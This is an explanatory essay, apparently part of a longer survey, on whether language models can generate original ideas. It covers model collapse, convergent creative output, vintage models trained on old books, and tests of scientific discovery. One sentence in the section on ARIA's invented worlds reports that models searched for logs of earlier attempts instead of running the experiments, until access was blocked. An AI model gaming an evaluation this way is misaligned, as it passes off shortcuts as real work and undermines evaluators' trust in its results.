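In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that even a model that had worked out something new would probably not write it down. His example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. Suppose a model has somehow worked out the solution. It has also learned that nobody has solved the problem, and it has learned what people usually write after such a prompt. Writing the solution would therefore be a worse prediction than continuing with what people usually write.

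A cleverer prompt, such as one saying that the text comes from a textbook published in 2050, may not help. On today's internet, such an opening mostly appears in discussions of prompting or in very odd forum posts, neither of which contains the solution to alignment. Instruction tuning makes the model predict an assistant's text instead, but that assistant doesn't know everything either, and would probably say that alignment is a hard problem with no agreed solution.

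Millidge accepts that a prompt with enough information might bring out knowledge stored in the model. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, the user must supply about 20 bits of information to make it likely, which may be nearly enough to derive the answer without the model. The user could also generate millions of answers and pick out the right one, but would need a way to recognise it.

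This rests on a more general claim that getting better at predicting text makes a model more truthful at first, but not later. A weak model improves at both by learning that Paris is the capital of France. Once it has learned the facts, it can lower its loss further by learning which mistakes people make and when. Millidge compares a model that happens to go beyond its data to a child who says "goed" before learning "went". More training could remove such overgeneralisations, including any useful ones, because it makes the model fit the data more closely.

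He also argues that observation alone doesn't determine causes. The same text can fit many explanations of why people wrote it, especially when it has millions of authors and a lot of noise. Even a perfect reasoner might have to divide its belief among many of these explanations. Scientists run experiments partly because changing one thing while holding the rest fixed can rule out explanations, but a base model can't run experiments. The orbit network had a similar problem with Newton's law.

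Sutskever and janus mainly discuss what a predictor could learn, while Millidge mostly discusses what it would write. His argument about prompts seems right, and janus partly anticipated it. Janus warned that knowledge might be hard to extract, and that asking for a finished article from the future is a bad way to solve a problem, because articles don't present the steps in the order someone would need to discover them. A model has a better chance if the prompt leads it to write out an investigation. Millidge allows that human text may imply enough about human thinking for a model to reach human-level intelligence, and that models probably contain some discoveries already. But he thinks they are surprisingly bad at combining what they know, which fits the 34 percent that Abreu and colleagues found.

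But Millidge concludes too quickly that, because internet text contains no superintelligent behaviour, better prediction of that text won't produce any. The first chess model's data contained no player rated above 1000, yet changing one setting outside the network made it play far better than that. Millidge's point about experiments is also weaker for text than for planetary positions. People write up the results of their experiments, and a model can learn from those, though it can't choose the next experiment. He also says that everything depends on the data, and that predicting records of a superintelligence at work could well produce one. Such records are hard to get, but reinforcement learning can create new data on tasks where someone or something can judge the results, which is how the mathematical systems discussed later went further.

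### When models learn from other models

Language models write more and more of the text on the web, so future models may imitate earlier models as well as people. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline model collapse. Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. A model that learns the frequencies in that sample exactly will never produce the word, and neither will any model trained only on its output. In later stages, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Errors also arise when a network is too small to represent the data or its training doesn't find the best fit.

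To test this, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, then trained a new copy on its output, and repeated this for nine generations. The first copy had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original text, but performance declined only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of it. The copies generated text by searching for likely continuations, which discards unusual ones much as a low temperature does.

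Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that new text on the web doesn't usually replace the old text. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, and either replaced the training text with each model's output or added the output to it. The loss rose and the later stories stopped making sense when they replaced the text, but the loss stayed the same or fell when they added to it. Giving the replacement models as much text as the others had, all of it synthetic, slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

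Their mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of model explains the difference. Take the error added by a single generation as 1. After n generations, the error in each case is about

Replace the data: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = n
Replace it with ever larger synthetic datasets: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n
Accumulate, at most: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After 100 generations, these sums are 100, about 5.2 and about 1.6. The second grows slowly without limit, but the third never exceeds 1.65, because the original data always remain in the mixture and each new generation has less influence than the last.

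Even with replacement, the damage can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that, in a simple model of word frequencies, the number of generations it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A training corpus of trillions of words would therefore lose common words very slowly, but it would lose names and facts mentioned only once or twice almost immediately.

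Accumulating data doesn't fully solve the problem either. In an experiment with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error still rose slowly and the faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes adding fresh human data at each round as one remedy. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) argues that collapse depends on whether errors from an unstable source can reach a model. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources.

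Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. *Position* (2025) counts eight in the research, some of which conflict, and argues that the popular account exaggerates the threat. *Context Collapse* (2026) spells out several of these definitions. The faces without glasses would count as collapse if it is defined as losing particular kinds of real data, but not if it is defined as a rapid and critical drop in performance.

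Low temperature improved the chess models' play by discarding the less common moves. But when Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data at each generation, text sampled at a low temperature made the loss rise faster, because it lacked variety that the next model needed. Even if a model avoids collapse, training on its unselected output can at best preserve what it already learned, because that output contains no new information about the world. But if a chess program keeps only the games it won, the results of those games add information that the original players didn't supply.

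## Open-ended writing and idea generation: how original and how varied the output is

A chess program can learn from its wins because the rules determine who won, but there is no such rule for which of two short stories is better, and a request for a story has no single right answer. For work like this, it matters how much of a model's output already appears in its training text and how much its outputs differ from one another.

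The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she names three forms. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted style or set of rules, such as a new fugue or a logic puzzle that has exactly one solution. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as 19th-century mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new geometries.

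Boden considers creativity part of ordinary intelligence and thinks AI can model all three forms of it. She regards whether a computer is "really" creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer. On her account, a system that only recombined existing material would still be capable of one form of creativity, which includes many human jokes, analogies and scientific ideas.

### Blurred copies and ten thousand choices

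The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has made two well-known arguments against this optimism. In a 2023 essay, he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding parts of an image, and software fills in the gaps with plausible guesses. Chiang thinks that a language model does the same with text and that its rewording looks like understanding only because it can't quote its sources exactly.

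A language model is certainly too small to store all its training text. But we learn little from Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG until we know how the model fills in what it didn't store. Image software blends neighbouring colours, whereas Othello-GPT predicted legal moves in positions it had not seen in training. Chiang himself noted that the best way to compress a long list of sums is to learn to add.

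Chiang (2024) also argues, in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, that art results from making a great many choices. A writer makes roughly 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story, while someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100. The program has to fill in the rest. It can average the choices of other writers, which makes the result bland, or imitate one writer, which makes it derivative.

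Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter gives similar proportions. The story has about 55,000 letters and spaces, so it contains about 55,000 bits, and the prompt contains about 550 bits. If the program always picks the most likely token, it adds no information, and the same prompt always gives the same story. At higher temperatures, random draws add the rest of the story's information.

The usual reply is that people recombine too. Shakespeare took the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from a poem by Arthur Brooke, who had taken it from earlier versions. This counters the charge that recombination can't be creative, but Shakespeare still had to choose the lines, so it doesn't address Chiang's point about choices. It is hard to test whether a draw from a probability distribution counts as a choice, much like Bender and Koller's question about communicative intent. Chiang's remark about averaging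 is easier to test because, if he is right, stories by models should resemble one another more than stories by people do.

### Four small tests of originality

It is hard to tell whether a model's story is original when the model has trained on much of the internet. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, therefore designed four small tasks for which they knew every training example. (Vaishnavh Nagarajan also co-designed the star puzzle.)

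| Task | What the model has to write | Kind of creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two items, then the "parent" that both are linked to | Combining |
| Triangle discovery | Three items that are all linked to one another | Combining |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of links that can be rearranged into a loop | Exploring |
| Line construction | A shuffled list of links that can be rearranged into a line | Exploring |

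The spy joke has the same form as sibling discovery, because "shoes" and "spies" both lead to "sneakers". In the two discovery tasks, the model must learn the links from its training examples and then find valid combinations that those examples don't include. In the construction tasks, a pattern that differs from a training example only in its names counts as a copy.

The score is

originality = number of different outputs that are valid and not in the training data / number of all outputs

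Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are valid. If 400 of the valid outputs are copies of training examples and the other 300 include only 200 different outputs, the score is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

Next-token training does badly at sibling discovery for much the same reason as in the star puzzle. The efficient method is to choose the parent first, then any two of its children. With 100 parents that have 50 children each, a model would need to learn 5,000 parent-child links. But the parent comes last in the text, and under teacher forcing the model can find it by looking up which parent the two children share. Once the model has learned this shortcut, training no longer rewards it for choosing a parent in advance. It then has to learn which child can follow which, across 245,000 ordered pairs. With too few examples to learn them all, it tends to repeat pairs from its training data.

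Training that hid the true answer, as in the star puzzle, raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks. Small transformers gained little or nothing from it. Diffusion models scored up to five times higher than next-token models of similar size. Low scores mostly came from copying the training data. The Gemma model copied much less when it had to predict several tokens at once.

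This result is weaker than the one from the star puzzle, where next-token training failed completely. Here the models learned something, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. But the result is stronger in that no reordering would help with three of these four tasks, because no token naturally comes first, whereas reversing the answer solved the star puzzle.

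As another source of randomness, the researchers put a string of random characters before each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings. Its outputs were varied and often original, even when it always picked the most likely token. The larger model produced almost nothing original with ordinary temperature sampling and no random string. Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why meaningless strings help. They suggest that a random string lets the model select one idea before writing, whereas temperature sampling requires it to keep many ideas open at every token. The method requires special training, and nobody knows how well it works on real text. The tasks don't test transformational creativity.

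### Rivers, lighthouses and a man called Elias

Real prompts give a less exact but more relevant test of variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 open-ended requests based on what users had asked a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. It then compared the answers' embeddings in pairs, on a similarity scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical ones would score 1.

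When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, both began an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models from the same company wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

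In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will always look more alike than answers to unrelated requests, because they share a topic, a length and a vocabulary. They compared answers that expressed different ideas about the same topic, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity score of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect.

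They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers. The average similarity between answers from the same model was still about 0.8, so the sameness persisted in newer models. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether 80 percent is unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers from paid participants online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

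*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by ten language models with stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum in response to the same prompts. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did, according to both human judges and automatic methods. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic plot that was close to many individual human stories, but their stories lacked the variety of the human ones, much as one would expect from Chiang's remark about averaging.

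Some details that models repeat are rare in human writing, so averaging human stories can't explain why they recur. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using five plain requests such as "Write a story." Just over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and a quarter included someone called Elias. At least one of eleven words, including "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The name was also rare in amateur fiction from Reddit and in the web text used to train Olmo 3.

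### Better stories, less variety

This sameness can spread to people who use the models. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), AI help could raise the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Each writer therefore has a reason to accept the help, even if readers get less varied stories.

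Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar loss of variety when people wrote essays with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. They found no significant loss when people wrote with GPT-3, the base model, which suggests that post-training is a cause. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike mainly because the model's contributions were alike, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

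### Prediction, preferences or temperature

Next-token prediction penalises too little variety as well as too much. Suppose 40 percent of writers compare time to a river and six other metaphors get 10 percent each. A predictor that matches these shares has an average loss of 2.5 bits per metaphor. One that gives the river 80 percent and divides the rest equally has a loss of about 3.1 bits. A perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 would be exactly as varied as its training text. Real predictors fall short of this, and Nagarajan's tasks show that one way they do so is by copying training examples. But copying would produce a wide range of copied stories, not thousands of stories with lighthouses.

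Training on preferences has a different effect. In the standard version, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model and ∝ means "in proportion to". *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an argument that the people who rate responses systematically prefer familiar text. If this preference adds α × log(old probability) to the reward, and the metaphors are otherwise equally good, the formula becomes

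new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

When α equals β, training squares the old probabilities, and the river's share rises from 40 to 73 percent. A temperature of 0.5 had the same effect on the best chess move in the earlier example, where it made blunders less likely. Here, the metaphors that become less likely had nothing wrong with them. Because training changes the model's parameters, the effect remains when a user chooses a temperature of 1.

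Low temperature can't be the main cause, because Jiang and Schaeffer both found the sameness at a temperature of 1. Raising it further helps little. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) found that higher temperatures made stories only slightly more novel and were more strongly linked to incoherence than to novelty. Thennal D K and Hatzel also found that changing the temperature didn't solve the problem.

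The best way to separate the causes is to follow one model through its training while holding the temperature fixed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this with the smaller Olmo 3 model, generating 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage across 15 kinds of task, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

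| Version of Olmo 3 | Instruction tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Post-training removed most of the variety, but much of it was gone before preference training began. Instruction tuning uses the ordinary next-token objective, so the narrowing at that stage probably came from the training examples. Two other language models wrote the examples for Olmo 3's Think version, and a model trained to predict text can learn to imitate a narrow set of texts as easily as a broad one. The Instruct version's examples came from more sources. Olmo 3's preference data also relied heavily on models, both to write the responses and to judge them, so human raters' preference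 for familiar text can't fully explain the lost variety.

Models lose variety at different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an analysis in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference optimization reduced it. Hamilton and Mimno's search of Olmo 3's post-training data also suggests that the later stages matter for stories. Only about 4 percent of the stories overall contained any of the eleven words, but the share rose from 3 percent in the instruction-tuning data to 8 percent in the preference data and 11 percent in the reinforcement-learning data. They suspect, but haven't tested, that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which appear in many of the other stories, and towards the harmless lighthouse keeper.

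Some of the variety that post-training removes is bad writing. On story prompts, the Think and Instruct versions lost 63 percent of the base model's variety, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety and won only about half of its comparisons. Higher general quality may not mean more originality, however. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports that post-trained models tend to produce pleasant writing rather than original writing. These models also pick 7 too often when asked for random numbers.

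Users can recover some of the variety by changing the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were any good. Changing the training may work better. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human judges compared three models trained to write varied stories and ranked the same one first for both quality and variety. The sameness therefore seems to result largely from how developers currently turn base models into assistants.

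### Research ideas before and after the experiment

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing to write and review research ideas. A language model generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Software removed the duplicates and ranked the rest. Without knowing who had written them, 79 reviewers rated full proposals, including 49 by experts and 49 by the model. They rated the model's ideas as more novel, with an average score of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. They rated the model's ideas as slightly less feasible, but that difference could have been due to chance.

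In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. They had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, and experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed.

| Score | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
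|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored higher than the human ones on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, though with so few projects this later difference could be due to chance. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and they evidently guessed too high for the model's. Boden defines a creative idea as both new and valuable, and the first study could measure only how valuable the ideas looked. The model also dates from 2024 and is far weaker than those available now.

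Even the novelty scores are uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues cite later work which found that AI-generated research ideas tend to be existing ideas in different words. A reviewer who hasn't read the source can mistake such an idea for a new one, and no reviewer has read everything in a model's training data.

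## Models trained only on old books: whether a predictor can reach ideas later than its data

It is hard to tell whether a model's idea is new without knowing what the model was trained on. An ordinary language model can derive the theory of relativity, for example, but its training text includes Einstein's papers and a century of textbooks explaining them. Asking it to pretend that it is 1904 doesn't help, because its parameters still hold what it learned from that text.

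A vintage language model avoids this problem because it trains only on text written before a chosen date. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Mentat's *The Einstein test* reports another version of his proposal, in which the model trains on text from before 1905 and must discover special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. Hassabis said current systems "clearly can't" do this.

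### Talkie, a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that they believed was the largest vintage model so far. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

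The researchers then measured how well talkie could predict nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Its loss per character was higher for events after 1930, rose most for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This mainly shows that the cutoff worked. It is a poor measure of foresight, because a description can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the event. For example, talkie would be bad at predicting the word "transistor", which dates from 1948, even if it could predict how electronics would develop.

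Talkie's forecasts are unreliable. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*, it predicted in reply to one user that another world war would break out in 1936 and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* reports a different forecast, that a second world war was unlikely. A model that samples its answers can produce both forecasts, so one correct forecast doesn't show that it can predict events.

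A correct answer about later events also may not be a prediction, because the model may have been trained on later text. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had built a filter to remove later text, but it missed some. Such text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old book.

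Talkie's most interesting test was in Python, a programming language created decades after Talkie's training text was written. The researchers showed vintage models and their modern twins a few Python functions, then gave them new problems with 100 attempts at each. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with more training computation. Every correct program they wrote was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

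With one of these small changes, talkie wrote a function that decodes a cipher. The prompt included the encoding function, which shifted each letter five places forward, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to shift each letter back. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but talkie could also have succeeded by luck, since it had 100 attempts. A model that solves a problem on only 2 percent of attempts has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100. The prompt also supplied the new language, so the test measures how well a model can learn from examples, not whether it could have invented programming.

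Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in summer 2026. In September, the page where they had announced talkie still described only the April model.

### Models from 1900 and 1913

Michael Hla came closer to running Hassabis's test. In 2026 he trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then gave it prompts about relativity and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and used a modern language model to judge the answers.

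Hla himself had doubts about the results, with good reason. Einstein explained the photoelectric effect in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets. An important clue was Philipp Lenard's 1902 report that brighter light releases more electrons without giving each one more energy. A model trained on text that stops in 1900 can get this clue only from the prompt, and whoever writes the prompt already knows which clue mattered. The judge also has access to Einstein's conclusion, so it may mistake a vague sentence for the right idea.

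Luo, Shinnick and colleagues presented TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, in *A Language Model from 1913* (June 2026). They trained it on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from library books. They also tried to keep modern influence out of post-training. Talkie's developers had used Claude to judge its answers during reinforcement learning, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists after that stage. Each answer in TypewriterLM's instruction-tuning data could use only words from one pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude helped to write the first 1,000 questions, but not the answers.

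Luo and colleagues also repeated the test of historical events, with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The vintage models predicted events after their cutoffs less well than earlier ones, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, did about equally well across the whole period. The vintage models' decline therefore can't be explained by recent events being harder for any model to predict.

They didn't test whether TypewriterLM could make discoveries, but their other results suggest what to expect. The table shows how several base models did on two sets of multiple-choice questions from school science tests. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

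| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis (listed as GPT-1900) | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

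Some of the questions may rely on science too recent for the older models. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing at school science is very unlikely to discover relativity. Its failure to do so wouldn't show that a better predictor must fail too.

Vintage models have an advantage in knowing their own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Given several possible answers to questions about knowledge and inference, talkie assigned the highest probability to the correct one 44 percent of the time, and its modern twin 34 percent. But when models had to write their own answers, the vintage models did much worse than commercial ones. Discovery depends on producing answers, because nobody can list a theory as an option before someone has thought of it.

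### Disguised episodes

Another approach is to use an ordinary model and disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns well-known discoveries into puzzles without their field's technical terms, to distinguish working out an answer from remembering it.

An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much disguising a scientific dispute can affect a model's answers about it. The researchers gave an open model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations from a dispute and asked which was the reinterpretation, meaning an account that makes the same predictions with fewer assumptions. For example, special relativity makes the same predictions as Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory without assuming an ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. The test used three historical disputes and two invented ones. In the disguised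 versions, the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless one and either kept or removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

| Dispute | Names kept | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
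| Two made-up disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so on average the disguise removed the model's advantage over guessing. Relativity was the exception because its formula is recognisable even with different letters. The researchers conclude that the model seemed to be recalling these five disputes rather than judging them.

The made-up disputes complicate that conclusion, because the model also did much better on them when the names were kept, even though they can't have been in its training data. Meaningful names must have helped in some way other than by pointing to a story in that data. People would also find a physics problem harder if nonsense words replaced "mass" and "speed". The study also ran only twelve trials for each version of each dispute, and it tested a single model that is far weaker than today's best.

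### Invented worlds

A model can't recall the laws of a world that someone has just made up. BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2* describes an "AI physicist" from MIT that in 2018 worked out the laws of several simulated worlds by watching a ball bounce, and combined some of them into more general laws. It also describes a 2009 program from Cornell University that found laws of motion in data from a swinging pendulum.

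ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) applies the idea to language models. ARIA, a British research funding agency, wanted to test the claim that models can find only simple consequences of rules they have already seen. It built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from Earth's, and ARIA keeps them secret so they don't end up in training data.

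The system, called Albert, uses a language model in several roles. It first explores the world with simulated instruments. The model then proposes hypotheses and experiments in one role, chooses which to test in another, and runs the experiment in a third. This repeats until the system submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Each model had three runs in each world, and ARIA counted the rules in its best run.

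GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the causal world, where GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen significantly over the previous six months.

ARIA didn't deduct points for wrong rules, so a long list of guesses would do no worse than a careful theory. In early runs, the models looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of repeating the experiments, until ARIA blocked their access.

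The results still count against the claim that ARIA set out to test. No text contained these rules, and the models found many of them by experiment. But a new rule doesn't have to involve a new concept. In an invented world where heavy objects float and light ones sink, a model could discover the rule using only the ideas of weight and floating. In Boden's terms, that would be exploratory creativity, not transformational. ARIA acknowledges this limit. It mentions the long-standing criticism that models can't invent categories or hypotheses that go against accepted ideas, leaves open whether the criticism is right, and calls for experiments that could settle it.

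### Zahavy's argument that models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with the criticism. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Peirce.

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | Rain wets the street and it rained, so the street is wet |
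| Induction | Many cases and results | A rule | The street was wet after every rainfall, so rain wets the street |
| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A case, or a new rule | Rain wets the street and the street is wet, so it probably rained |

He accepts that language models are good at induction and quickly getting better at deduction, but argues that general relativity required abduction. When Einstein began working on it, Newton's theory of gravity fit the evidence well. The one known discrepancy was that Mercury's orbit turned by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory implied, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to learn from.

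Zahavy also considers the view that discovery is a form of compression. General relativity unites inertia and gravity in one compact theory, but Einstein had to work through years of complicated and mistaken equations to reach it. A system that always chose the shorter description might have added the planet Vulcan instead, since an extra planet takes only a few numbers to describe, while curved space needs a new branch of mathematics.

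Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because it starts from premises, and Einstein lacked the premises he needed. He found the most important one in 1907, when he imagined that someone falling off a roof would feel no gravity. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in an elevator accelerating through empty space. Anything the physicist drops seems to fall to the floor, as it would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent. Zahavy argues that Einstein could reach this conclusion because he was simulating a bodily experience, and that language models, which only have words, are "structurally incapable" of doing the same. He proposes giving AI systems interactive simulations of the physical world, in which they could, for example, cut an elevator's cable and observe the result.

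He thinks a current model could plausibly do the rest and derive the equations of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years, when they rejected a nearly correct equation because they wrongly thought it contradicted Newton's law for weak gravity.

Einstein published the equivalence of acceleration and gravity in 1907, so the training data in Hassabis's test, which runs up to 1911, could already include it. If Zahavy is right, the model would then have to do only the part of the work that he thinks current models can do. A cutoff before 1907 would test whether a model could come up with the equivalence on its own.

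### Replies to Zahavy

Zahavy's definition of abduction covers some ordinary reasoning. For example, a model infers a case from a result when it uses an error message to work out which line of code caused the error. Inventing a new rule is harder. Zahavy's example of a test for this is ARC-AGI, which asks the solver to infer a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported a verified score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 on the first version of the test. Zahavy says that ARC-AGI tests the logical leap but leaves out the physical sensation that guided Einstein. His claim that models can't jump therefore depends on whether the leap needs that sensation.

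In particle physics, it often hasn't. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* looks at eight cases in which physicists formed a new concept, and finds that in four of them the reason was mathematical consistency and not a new measurement. Physicists gave quarks a property called colour, for instance, because their theory would otherwise have forbidden a particle made of three identical quarks. Nobody has any bodily experience of a quark's colour. (The researchers don't take this as good news for AI. They say that a system would need a formal theory in which to prove theorems, and that they know of no discovery system that has one.)

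Consistency could also supply the error signal that Zahavy says was missing. He accepts that an AI might notice that Maxwell's equations for light conflict with Newton's idea of time, much as it might notice a bug in a program, but he points out that finding a fault is different from knowing how to fix it. Still, a system that can recognise a fault can also test possible repairs and keep trying. Whether it would find the right repair in a reasonable time depends on how many there are to try and how good its guesses are, and we can't settle either question by argument.

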